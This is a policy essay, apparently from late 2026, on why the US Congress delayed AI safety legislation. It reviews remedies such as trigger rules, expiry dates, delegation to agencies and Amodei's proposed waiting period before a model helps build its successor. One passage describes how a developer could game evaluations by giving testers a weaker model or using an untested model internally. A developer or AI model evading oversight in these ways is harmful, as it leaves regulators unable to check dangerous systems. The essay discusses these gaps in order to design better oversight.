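This dispute makes a federal safety law harder to pass because it divides even the people who want one. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) described a June draft that would have limited state laws for three years. Some safety advocates disliked the bill because it would replace existing state laws with a federal law that might be weak. In October, Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which would have overridden SB 53, a California law the company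 had supported. After criticism, Anthropic said it would revise that part, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Both sides can therefore prefer no federal law to the wrong one. But delay also hurts industry. O'Bagy warned that more states would legislate with every month that Congress waited. Many technology companies want a federal law soon, provided that it is light and replaces the states' rules, so it is too simple to say that they lobby for inaction.

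### Two laws passed within two weeks

Congress can act much faster when it wants to. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, the Treasury sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion to buy bad assets from banks. The House rejected an expanded version on 29 September, and the Dow Jones share index fell by 7% that day. Dozens of members changed their votes, and on 3 October the House passed an amended bill. President George W. Bush signed it that afternoon, 13 days after the request.

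The CARES Act, the main Covid-19 relief package, became law even faster. The Senate's Republican leader presented it on 19 March 2020, the Senate passed it 96–0 on 25 March, and Trump signed it two days later. It provided about $2.2 trillion for households, businesses and hospitals.

Both laws passed in election years, when neither party controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency together. The bank rescue passed a month before a presidential election, and Congress put off its campaign recess to finish it. So an approaching election and a divided government are not enough to explain what happened in September 2026, when Republicans held both houses and the White House.

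The president's position was the largest difference. Bush in 2008 and Trump in 2020 asked for the emergency laws and pressed their own party to vote for them, but in 2026 Trump thought AI needed hardly any new rules. Members of Congress in 2008 and 2020 could also see the harm from delay every day in share prices, closed businesses and hospital admissions. By September 2026, AI agents had entered outside computer systems but had done little damage that a voter would notice.

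Both emergency laws mainly spent money, which is easier to do quickly than regulating an industry. The Treasury, the tax authority and state unemployment offices already existed, and Congress left many decisions to them. Less than two weeks after the bank rescue passed, for example, the Treasury dropped its plan to buy banks' bad assets and bought shares in the banks instead. In April 2008, two Treasury officials, one of them Phillip Swagel, now CBO's director, had already drafted options for rescuing the banks. An AI safety law has to specify which developers it covers and who will check them, and the government has much less experience of doing this.

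Acting quickly led to mistakes. Government auditors found that by the end of April 2020 the government had sent almost 1.1 million relief payments, worth about $1.4 billion, to people who had died. That is a tiny share of the $2.2 trillion, and most of the programmes were temporary, so their mistakes ended with them. A permanent regulation written in four days could do harm for longer, which supports Johnson's demand for care.

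Neither law shows that Congress can act ahead of a fast-growing threat. House prices had been falling for about two years before the bank rescue, and Covid-19 had been spreading in the United States for at least two months before the CARES Act. Supporters of an AI law were asking Congress to act before the main damage, which is harder.

### What held Congress back

Johnson's wish to treat AI like earlier technologies is the clearest statement of the assumption of gradual change in this episode. But his fear of China depends on the opposite belief, because a pause of a few months could cost the United States its lead only if AI improves a great deal in that time. The fear seems sincere, since Johnson later supported tighter controls on chip exports despite the chipmaker Nvidia's long campaign to sell more to China. He appears to believe both that AI is moving fast and that the usual way of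 making laws is still good enough.

Trump's claim that critics were talking about "things that won't happen" shows a different view of the risk. Somebody who thinks a catastrophe is impossible has no reason to hurry, however quickly AI improves. Teaching him about doubling times would not change his mind, but a serious accident might.

The belief in gradual change probably mattered more before 2023. The witnesses in 2016 put the dangers far in the future, and Beyer's colleagues felt no urgency. Since 2023, most leading members of Congress have said that AI is important and moving fast, but they have disagreed about what to do.

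Party conflict explains some of this, most clearly the failure of the data-centre bill. Democrats also expected to win at least one house in November and seemed ready to wait for a stronger position. But divisions within each party were as much of an obstacle as the division between them. Republicans blocked Kennedy's bill, a Republican called for the special session, and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon spoke in favour of restricting AI at the same event as Bernie Sanders.

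Congressional procedure made it easier for disagreement to block a bill. A single senator could stop the fast route, the ordinary route needed 60 votes, and several committees shared responsibility for AI. In 2008 and 2020 party leaders got around such obstacles by negotiating directly with each other and the White House, and they could have done so again if they had agreed on a bill. The effect of lobbying is harder to judge. It has clearly shaped the fight over state laws, but there is little direct evidence that it stopped a safety bill in September, when some of the most powerful companies were publicly asking for a slowdown.

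The president's opposition and the lack of an agreed bill therefore best explain the outcome in September. Better forecasts of AI progress would probably not have changed it.

### After the elections

Democrats won both houses on 3 November. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. From January the party will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It will still be four votes short of the 60 it normally needs to pass bills in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house, so if every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House.

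They have not agreed on how to proceed either. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a Senate committee on AI, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wanted a joint one with the House. Some incoming committee leaders in the House lobbied against a similar panel there to protect their powers. Cruz said taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense", but he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

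Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, published a revised outline of the bill on 19 November. It would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. These changes should win over some safety advocates, but Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, has not yet agreed to them. A new House caucus on AI safety, co-led by Beyer, plans to help write bills and advise Congress after incidents.

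Congress may pass a law on chip exports sooner. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill on them by 42 votes to 2 in January. Members of both parties now want to put restrictions into the annual defence bill, which gives them a deadline because Congress hopes to pass it before the end of the year. Johnson and Jeffries both support the idea. Johnson gave fear of China as a reason not to regulate AI companies, but the same fear is a reason to legislate quickly on chip exports.

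A safety law will take longer. In early December there was still no consensus on what it should contain, although 64% of Americans in a September poll thought AI was developing too fast. If Congress introduced a bill in January and passed it as quickly as the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the bill would become law in December 2027, 15 months after the House left to campaign. Even at METR's long-run rate, time horizons would have grown more than fourfold in those 15 months.

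## Proposals to speed up institutions or slow development

Proposals for avoiding delays like those in Brussels and Washington either shorten the policy lag or slow the technology. During a lag of length $L$, AI grows by a factor of $2^{L/d}$, where $d$ is its doubling time. The first kind of proposal reduces $L$ and the second increases $d$, so doubling $d$ limits growth during the lag exactly as much as halving $L$.

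Dario Amodei has argued for both speeding up institutions and slowing AI development. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. His main remedy then was mandatory testing. Since September he has also called for AI development to slow down.

### Deciding in advance

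A trigger rule takes effect when a stated measurement or event occurs. Legislators debate the rule beforehand, so almost no time is spent deciding once the trigger is met. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of stock exchanges, which stop trading when prices fall to a level fixed in advance. American exchanges adopted such halts after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rule, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index stops trading for 15 minutes, which happened automatically four times in March 2020.

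A badly set trigger can hasten what it was meant to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced a stock market circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the markets for the day after a 7% fall. Shares fell through both levels on two of the first four trading days, apparently because investors rushed to sell before trading halted. Regulators then suspended the rule.

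Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, proposes that an AI law include default rules that apply automatically if the regulator misses a deadline, as Congress did for hazardous waste. The Environmental Protection Agency had issued its first rules under a 1976 waste law about two years late. In 1984 Congress set dates after which companies could not bury untreated hazardous waste unless the agency had written treatment standards. The agency met the deadlines or came close, and companies also had reason to want the standards because the default was a ban. But haste may have led to flaws in the standards, since a federal appeals court threw out parts of the last set in 1992.

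A rule that takes effect automatically works only as long as the legislature doesn't override it. The EU, for example, postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems just before they were due to start.

### A trigger rule for AI

An invented example shows what a trigger rule for AI would need. Suppose Congress passed this one:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Measurement | Time horizon at 50% success, on tasks the developer has not seen |
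| Level | 160 hours, about a month of human work |
| Action | For 90 days the developer may not use the model to help build its successor, while evaluators check the model's behaviour and the company's security |
| Certification | Two evaluators, whom a federal agency licenses, assigns and pays; the rule applies if either one's central estimate reaches 160 hours |

The longest time horizon in November 2026 was 27 hours. It would reach 160 hours around August 2027 if it kept doubling every 3.6 months, or around May 2028 if it doubled every seven months, as it used to. The main attraction of a trigger is that Congress would not have to choose between these forecasts, and someone who expects AI to stall gives up very little by voting for one.

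The measurement is too imprecise for a sharp limit, though. METR's estimate of 12 hours in early 2026 had a range of about 5 to 66 hours, and progress from the bottom of that range to the top would take 13 months at the faster rate. A law that used the top of the range instead of the central estimate would apply many months earlier. METR also had to replace its tasks during 2026, so the law would need a procedure for choosing new ones.

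A developer could game the rule by giving evaluators a weaker version of its model or too little computing time for each answer. It could also use its strongest model internally and never submit it. Testing would therefore have to come before internal use, and evaluators would need to see what staff were using. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators the same access as employees, but Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are withholding some of it to protect their intellectual property. He adds that Anthropic has written one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and keeps another for its own use, so a company can comply on paper without the law affecting how it works.

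The rule could also apply to a model that is excellent at software but otherwise harmless, and miss one that programs poorly but could help design a pathogen. As in China, a developer whose model was approaching 160 hours might hurry to get as much research out of it as possible before the next test.

Finding certifiers may be harder than choosing the number. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which examines OpenAI's proposals for regulation, concludes that most of what such a scheme needs, including threshold definitions and bodies to assess companies, does not exist yet. As an easier start, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that each laboratory publish how long it takes to build a new system and how long it takes to check one. A law could later require a stop when checking takes longer than building. A company could shorten its checking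 time by checking less, but it can publish both figures without waiting for anyone else.

### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

A law with an expiry date lapses unless the legislature renews it, so an outdated rule can't stay in force just because no one repeals it. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* proposes a three-year "learning period" in which states could not pass certain kinds of AI law. The restriction would then end automatically.

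American surveillance law shows that an expiry date can force a decision. In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk under a section of the Patriot Act. That section was due to expire on 1 June 2015. Congress let it lapse for a day, then passed a replacement that ended bulk collection. Without the expiry date, supporters of the programme could have kept it going by blocking any new bill.

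Expiry dates can also remove protections. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and in 2004 it let the ban expire without deciding it had been a mistake. An AI safety law with an expiry date could lapse the same way, because 41 senators can block a renewal. Expiry dates therefore suit emergency powers and limits on state laws better than safety duties.

A scheduled review carries less risk because the law stays in force. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) would have regulators reconsider at least once a year which developers the rules cover. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, those developers would also publish a risk report every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. But a review mainly helps people notice problems sooner. California's annual review of its compute threshold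 ends in a recommendation, and the legislature still has to pass a law to change it.

### Letting experts decide

A legislature can also set the aim of a law and leave the technical details to people who can change them faster. Kornbluh describes a plan by Senator Mark Kelly that would give the federal standards agency, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies six months to define levels of AI hazard and the safeguards for each. The plan is based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs. Anthropic's framework would let a government agency block or withdraw a dangerous AI model, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

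David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, expects such an agency to become a bottleneck. In remarks quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), he calls the idea a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and points out that aviation and drug regulators take years to approve new products.

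The history of drug approval supports part of his argument. Around 1990 the Food and Drug Administration typically took about two years to review a new drug. In 1992 Congress let it charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, on the condition that it meet review deadlines, and by the end of the decade the typical time had fallen to about one year. So the length of a queue depends heavily on staffing. Kornbluh puts the budget of the government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, against $2.1 billion for overseeing drugs, which suggests that a queue for AI models would be long unless Congress paid for many more testers. The deadlines may also have caused mistakes. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, though the agency disputed the analysis.

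Delegation also moves decisions away from people whom voters can remove. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but never discusses how to control the officials who could shut it down. The problem has grown worse in the United States, where, as Kornbluh explains, the Supreme Court now allows the president to dismiss the heads of most independent agencies and has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' reading of the law. An AI agency created in 2025 would probably have followed a president who thought the warnings were a hoax. Kornbluh wants the law to impose specific duties and deadlines that citizens and state attorneys general could enforce in court. That would restrain a hostile president but also make the rules slower to change.

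Agencies can't simply start slowing AI development without Congress. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog notes that no federal law mentions training runs or limits on AI capability, and that no president has used emergency economic powers to slow a technology. Even when officials have the power to act, they may be slow to use it, as the European Commission has been with the AI Act's compute threshold.

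### Money and plans ready beforehand

A reserve fund lets an agency respond before Congress votes on emergency spending. In late January 2020 the US health department made up to $105 million available for the Covid-19 response from a standing fund for infectious diseases. President Trump signed the first emergency spending law more than a month later, on 6 March. Despite the early money, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out faulty test kits in February, so a fund works best for an agency that already knows how to do the job.

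Kornbluh wants an agency for AI with its own source of income, like the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its budget from the Federal Reserve. This arrangement frees the bureau from late appropriations but gives it less protection from politics. In February 2025, the bureau's acting director requested no money from the Federal Reserve for the next quarter and ordered most work to stop. In July, Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by nearly half.

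Planning for several scenarios prepares an institution for outcomes that its main forecast leaves out. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear*, warned that AI progress might stall, that politicians would then stop listening to warnings, and that progress might restart suddenly with cheaper chips and many more users. No such plateau has occurred. Leicht advised training regulators and giving them access and tools instead of writing rules for one expected path. This approach would have been just as useful during the fast progress that followed.

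Scenarios have the most effect when a decision depends on them. In 2009 the Federal Reserve calculated how the 19 largest American banks would fare in a deeper recession, and ordered ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. But a set of scenarios can all leave out the same possibility. The Fed's severe scenario for 2022 assumed interest rates near zero, and in March 2023 rising rates brought down Silicon Valley Bank. The bank had not yet had to take the test, but passing it would have shown little about whether the bank could survive rising rates. Similarly, even the IEA's most ambitious scenario for solar power was too low. A committee planning for AI would need at least one scenario that most of its members found implausible.

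### The case for general law

All these devices assume that AI needs its own rules. Dickinson thinks it mostly doesn't. He argues that hasty rules can lock in early designs, discourage experiments and protect established firms, and that when formal rules take too long to write, agencies turn to informal guidance, which is harder for the public to challenge. General law on negligence, fraud and contract applies to a new product on the day it appears, so no one has to wait for it to be written. Hyperdimensional adds that AI companies lack the special protection from lawsuits that federal law gives internet platforms.

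Courts have adapted general law to new machines before. In 1916 New York's highest court held that Buick could be liable to a driver whose car had a defective wheel, even though he had bought the car from a dealer and no statute on cars required the ruling. That principle lasted longer than many specific rules about early cars. Courts did much worse with asbestos. Doctors had documented the disease it caused by the 1930s, but injured workers began winning large cases only in the 1970s, and many manufacturers then went bankrupt before paying everyone.

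General law therefore deals well with harms that are visible, limited and traceable to a company that can pay. It offers little against a catastrophe, because nobody can collect enough damages to make up for it. In his November essay, as Mowshowitz quotes it, Amodei says that he wants "regulation in addition to existing product liability rules" and that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued. This combination is sensible and keeps the older law in place if the newer one fails.

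### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

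Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter asks for preparation for a slowdown, not for the slowdown to begin. Its proposal would in effect shorten the lag between deciding to slow AI and being able to do so, because governments would build the mechanisms before they had decided to use them. That preparation can take years. The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating over medium-range missiles in 1981 but did not sign a treaty allowing them to inspect each other's missile sites until 1987.

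The signatories wanted government help because the laboratories face what an Axios headline calls a prisoner's dilemma (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Every laboratory might prefer that all of them slow down, but one that slows alone falls behind the others and makes the world hardly any safer. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the legislators behind three state AI safety laws asked the companies to agree on a pace among themselves.

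Scientists have reached such an agreement once. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 replaced the moratorium with safety rules. The US government issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, as experience suggested that the risks were smaller than feared. But most of the researchers depended on public grants, and no company had built a business on the technique. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone made computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026. A company with such commitments has much more to lose from waiting than a biologist had in 1974.

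### What waiting teaches and costs

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models the decision to wait. In the model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and at first nobody knows which. People can learn by doing, expanding its use and seeing what happens, or they can wait while research and time reveal more. Expansion is irreversible, so learning by doing can spread a harmful technology, but waiting delays the benefits of a good one.

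A small example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a technology brings society a gain of 10 a year and a 20% chance that it causes a loss of 30 a year. Introducing it now is worth 2 a year on average. Over two years, with the second year counting 90% as much as the first, that makes 3.8. If society waits a year instead, and has a chance $q$ of finding out which kind of technology it has, the expected value is

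$$0.9 \times \bigl(8q + 2(1-q)\bigr)$$

Waiting is worth 7.2 if the truth is certain to come out and 1.8 if it is certain not to. Waiting is better than going ahead when $q$, the probability that the truth comes out, is above about 37%. A delay in which nobody studies the technology therefore only loses value.

Suppose a firm gets the full gain but bears only a third of the harm. Going ahead is then worth 6 a year to the firm, or 11.4 over two years, while waiting is worth at most 7.2, so it will go ahead even if a year's delay would certainly reveal the truth.

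Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm can expand the technology by each date:

$$\ell_t \le \bar{\ell}_t$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the level the firm chooses at time $t$, and $\bar{\ell}_t$ is the level society would choose given what the regulator knows by then. The cap rises faster after good news and stops rising after bad news. Below the cap, the firm can choose freely. The firm likes risk more than society does, so if it goes slower than the cap, it has probably learned something worrying, and the regulator gains by not interfering. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best worst-case result, whatever the firm privately knows and however much it likes risk. It is also essentially the only such policy that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

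In an extension, waiting also gives people time to make the technology safer, for example by passing laws or developing vaccines, which makes a lower cap more attractive.

The model has one firm and no rivals, so it doesn't address the prisoner's dilemma. It also assumes that the regulator can move the cap as soon as it learns something. If only a legislature could change the cap, and took more than two years to do it, the cap would adapt very little. A good speed limit therefore needs an institution that can adjust it quickly. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be and who should set it. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now looks premature, because people have learned a great deal from continued development and it has not caused significant harm.

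### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", proposes a speed limit of this general kind. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists its five elements:

- Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
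- Outside evaluators would work inside companies with access like an employee's.
- Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a stronger one.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

The waiting period targets recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps build a better one. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety research, and Amodei wants a qualified agency to be able to extend a waiting period set by law.

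A wait of 90 days would delay the next model by less than 90 days, because researchers could go on working with the previous model. If the wait lasts $W$ days and the new model makes research $s$ times as fast as the old one did, the delay is

$$W\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

| Speed-up from the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | From 60 days | From 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 3 days | 14 days | 21 days |
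| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The delay works like a control rod because it grows as the feedback gets stronger. It would be modest at present. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. That speedup comes from all the company's AI tools together, so research with one new model is probably less than twice as fast as with its predecessor.

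Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who co-sponsors the bill to ban superintelligence, considers the plan too weak. Amodei replies that a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI went further than Amodei in one respect by proposing limits on how capable AI may become relative to people.

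### Rivals and "regulatory capture"

In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks answered the September call for a slowdown with "go ahead", telling Amodei and Altman that their companies lead the field and need nobody's permission to slow down. Anthropic has since delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. But it adopted a 14-day wait while asking Congress for one of 60 to 90 days, which suggests that a company will do much less alone than it wants everyone to do.

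An American law would not bind China. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, reports that China's *Global Times* newspaper attacked the September proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, and that Trump rejected it too. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait set each model back 45 days and companies released two such models a year, a six-month lead would last about two years, assuming China kept its present pace. The plan therefore depends partly on three bills on chip exports, which Amodei supports. Congress may add them to the defence bill, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*.

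Sacks also calls the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulated companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that large laboratories can afford the fixed costs of audits, but makers of small custom models can't. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites as a precedent the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier.

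Anthropic's June framework largely avoids the problem of fixed costs. It would cover only developers that train models with more than $10^{25}$ operations and either earn more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up with a small custom model would face no audit. The drawback is that smaller models can also be dangerous, as VandeHei and Allen note, especially if anyone can download and alter them.

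The charge is stronger against the people who would do the checking. Sacks says METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", and few other organisations have comparable experience. An agency that assigned and paid the evaluators would reduce the conflict of interest, but would not remove it while most experts came from the same small circle. Amodei's plan can be self-interested and still be right about the danger, so Congress would do better to change who writes and certifies the rules than to reject the plan because of who proposed it.

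### What 90 days could buy

The table compares a 90-day wait with some of the delays in earlier cases.

| Delay | Length | Number of 90-day waits |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 months | 13 |
| Army software, from need to contract | 31 months | 10 |
| SB 53, from signing to the first likely change of threshold | 27 months | 9 |
| EU nudification ban, from the Grok scandal to the ban applying | 11 months | 4 |
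| Digital Omnibus, from proposal to law | 8 months | 3 |
| US bank rescue of 2008, from request to law | 13 days | less than one |

A single wait would be too short to pass an ordinary statute or budget, let alone build a power line, but it would allow a good deal of checking. During its six-week delay, Anthropic moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller experiments continued, so the company lost less than six weeks of progress. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May, before the attack on Hugging Face became public, but according to Rosenbacke and colleagues they did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. A wait of 60 to 90 days would have been just long enough for that discovery.

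Officials could also act within 90 days if they already had a reserve fund and the authority to extend the wait or block the model. Without that authority, they might learn that a model was dangerous and then have to ask Congress to pass a law.

Repeated waits would slow AI somewhat over a longer period. If a company produces a much stronger model every six months and each one doubles the speed of research, a 90-day wait each time lengthens the cycle to about seven and a half months. If the growth of time horizons slowed in proportion, their doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to about 4.5, and growth over a two-year lag would fall from about 100-fold to about 40-fold. Halving the lag without the waits would reduce growth to tenfold, and doing both would reduce it to about sixfold.
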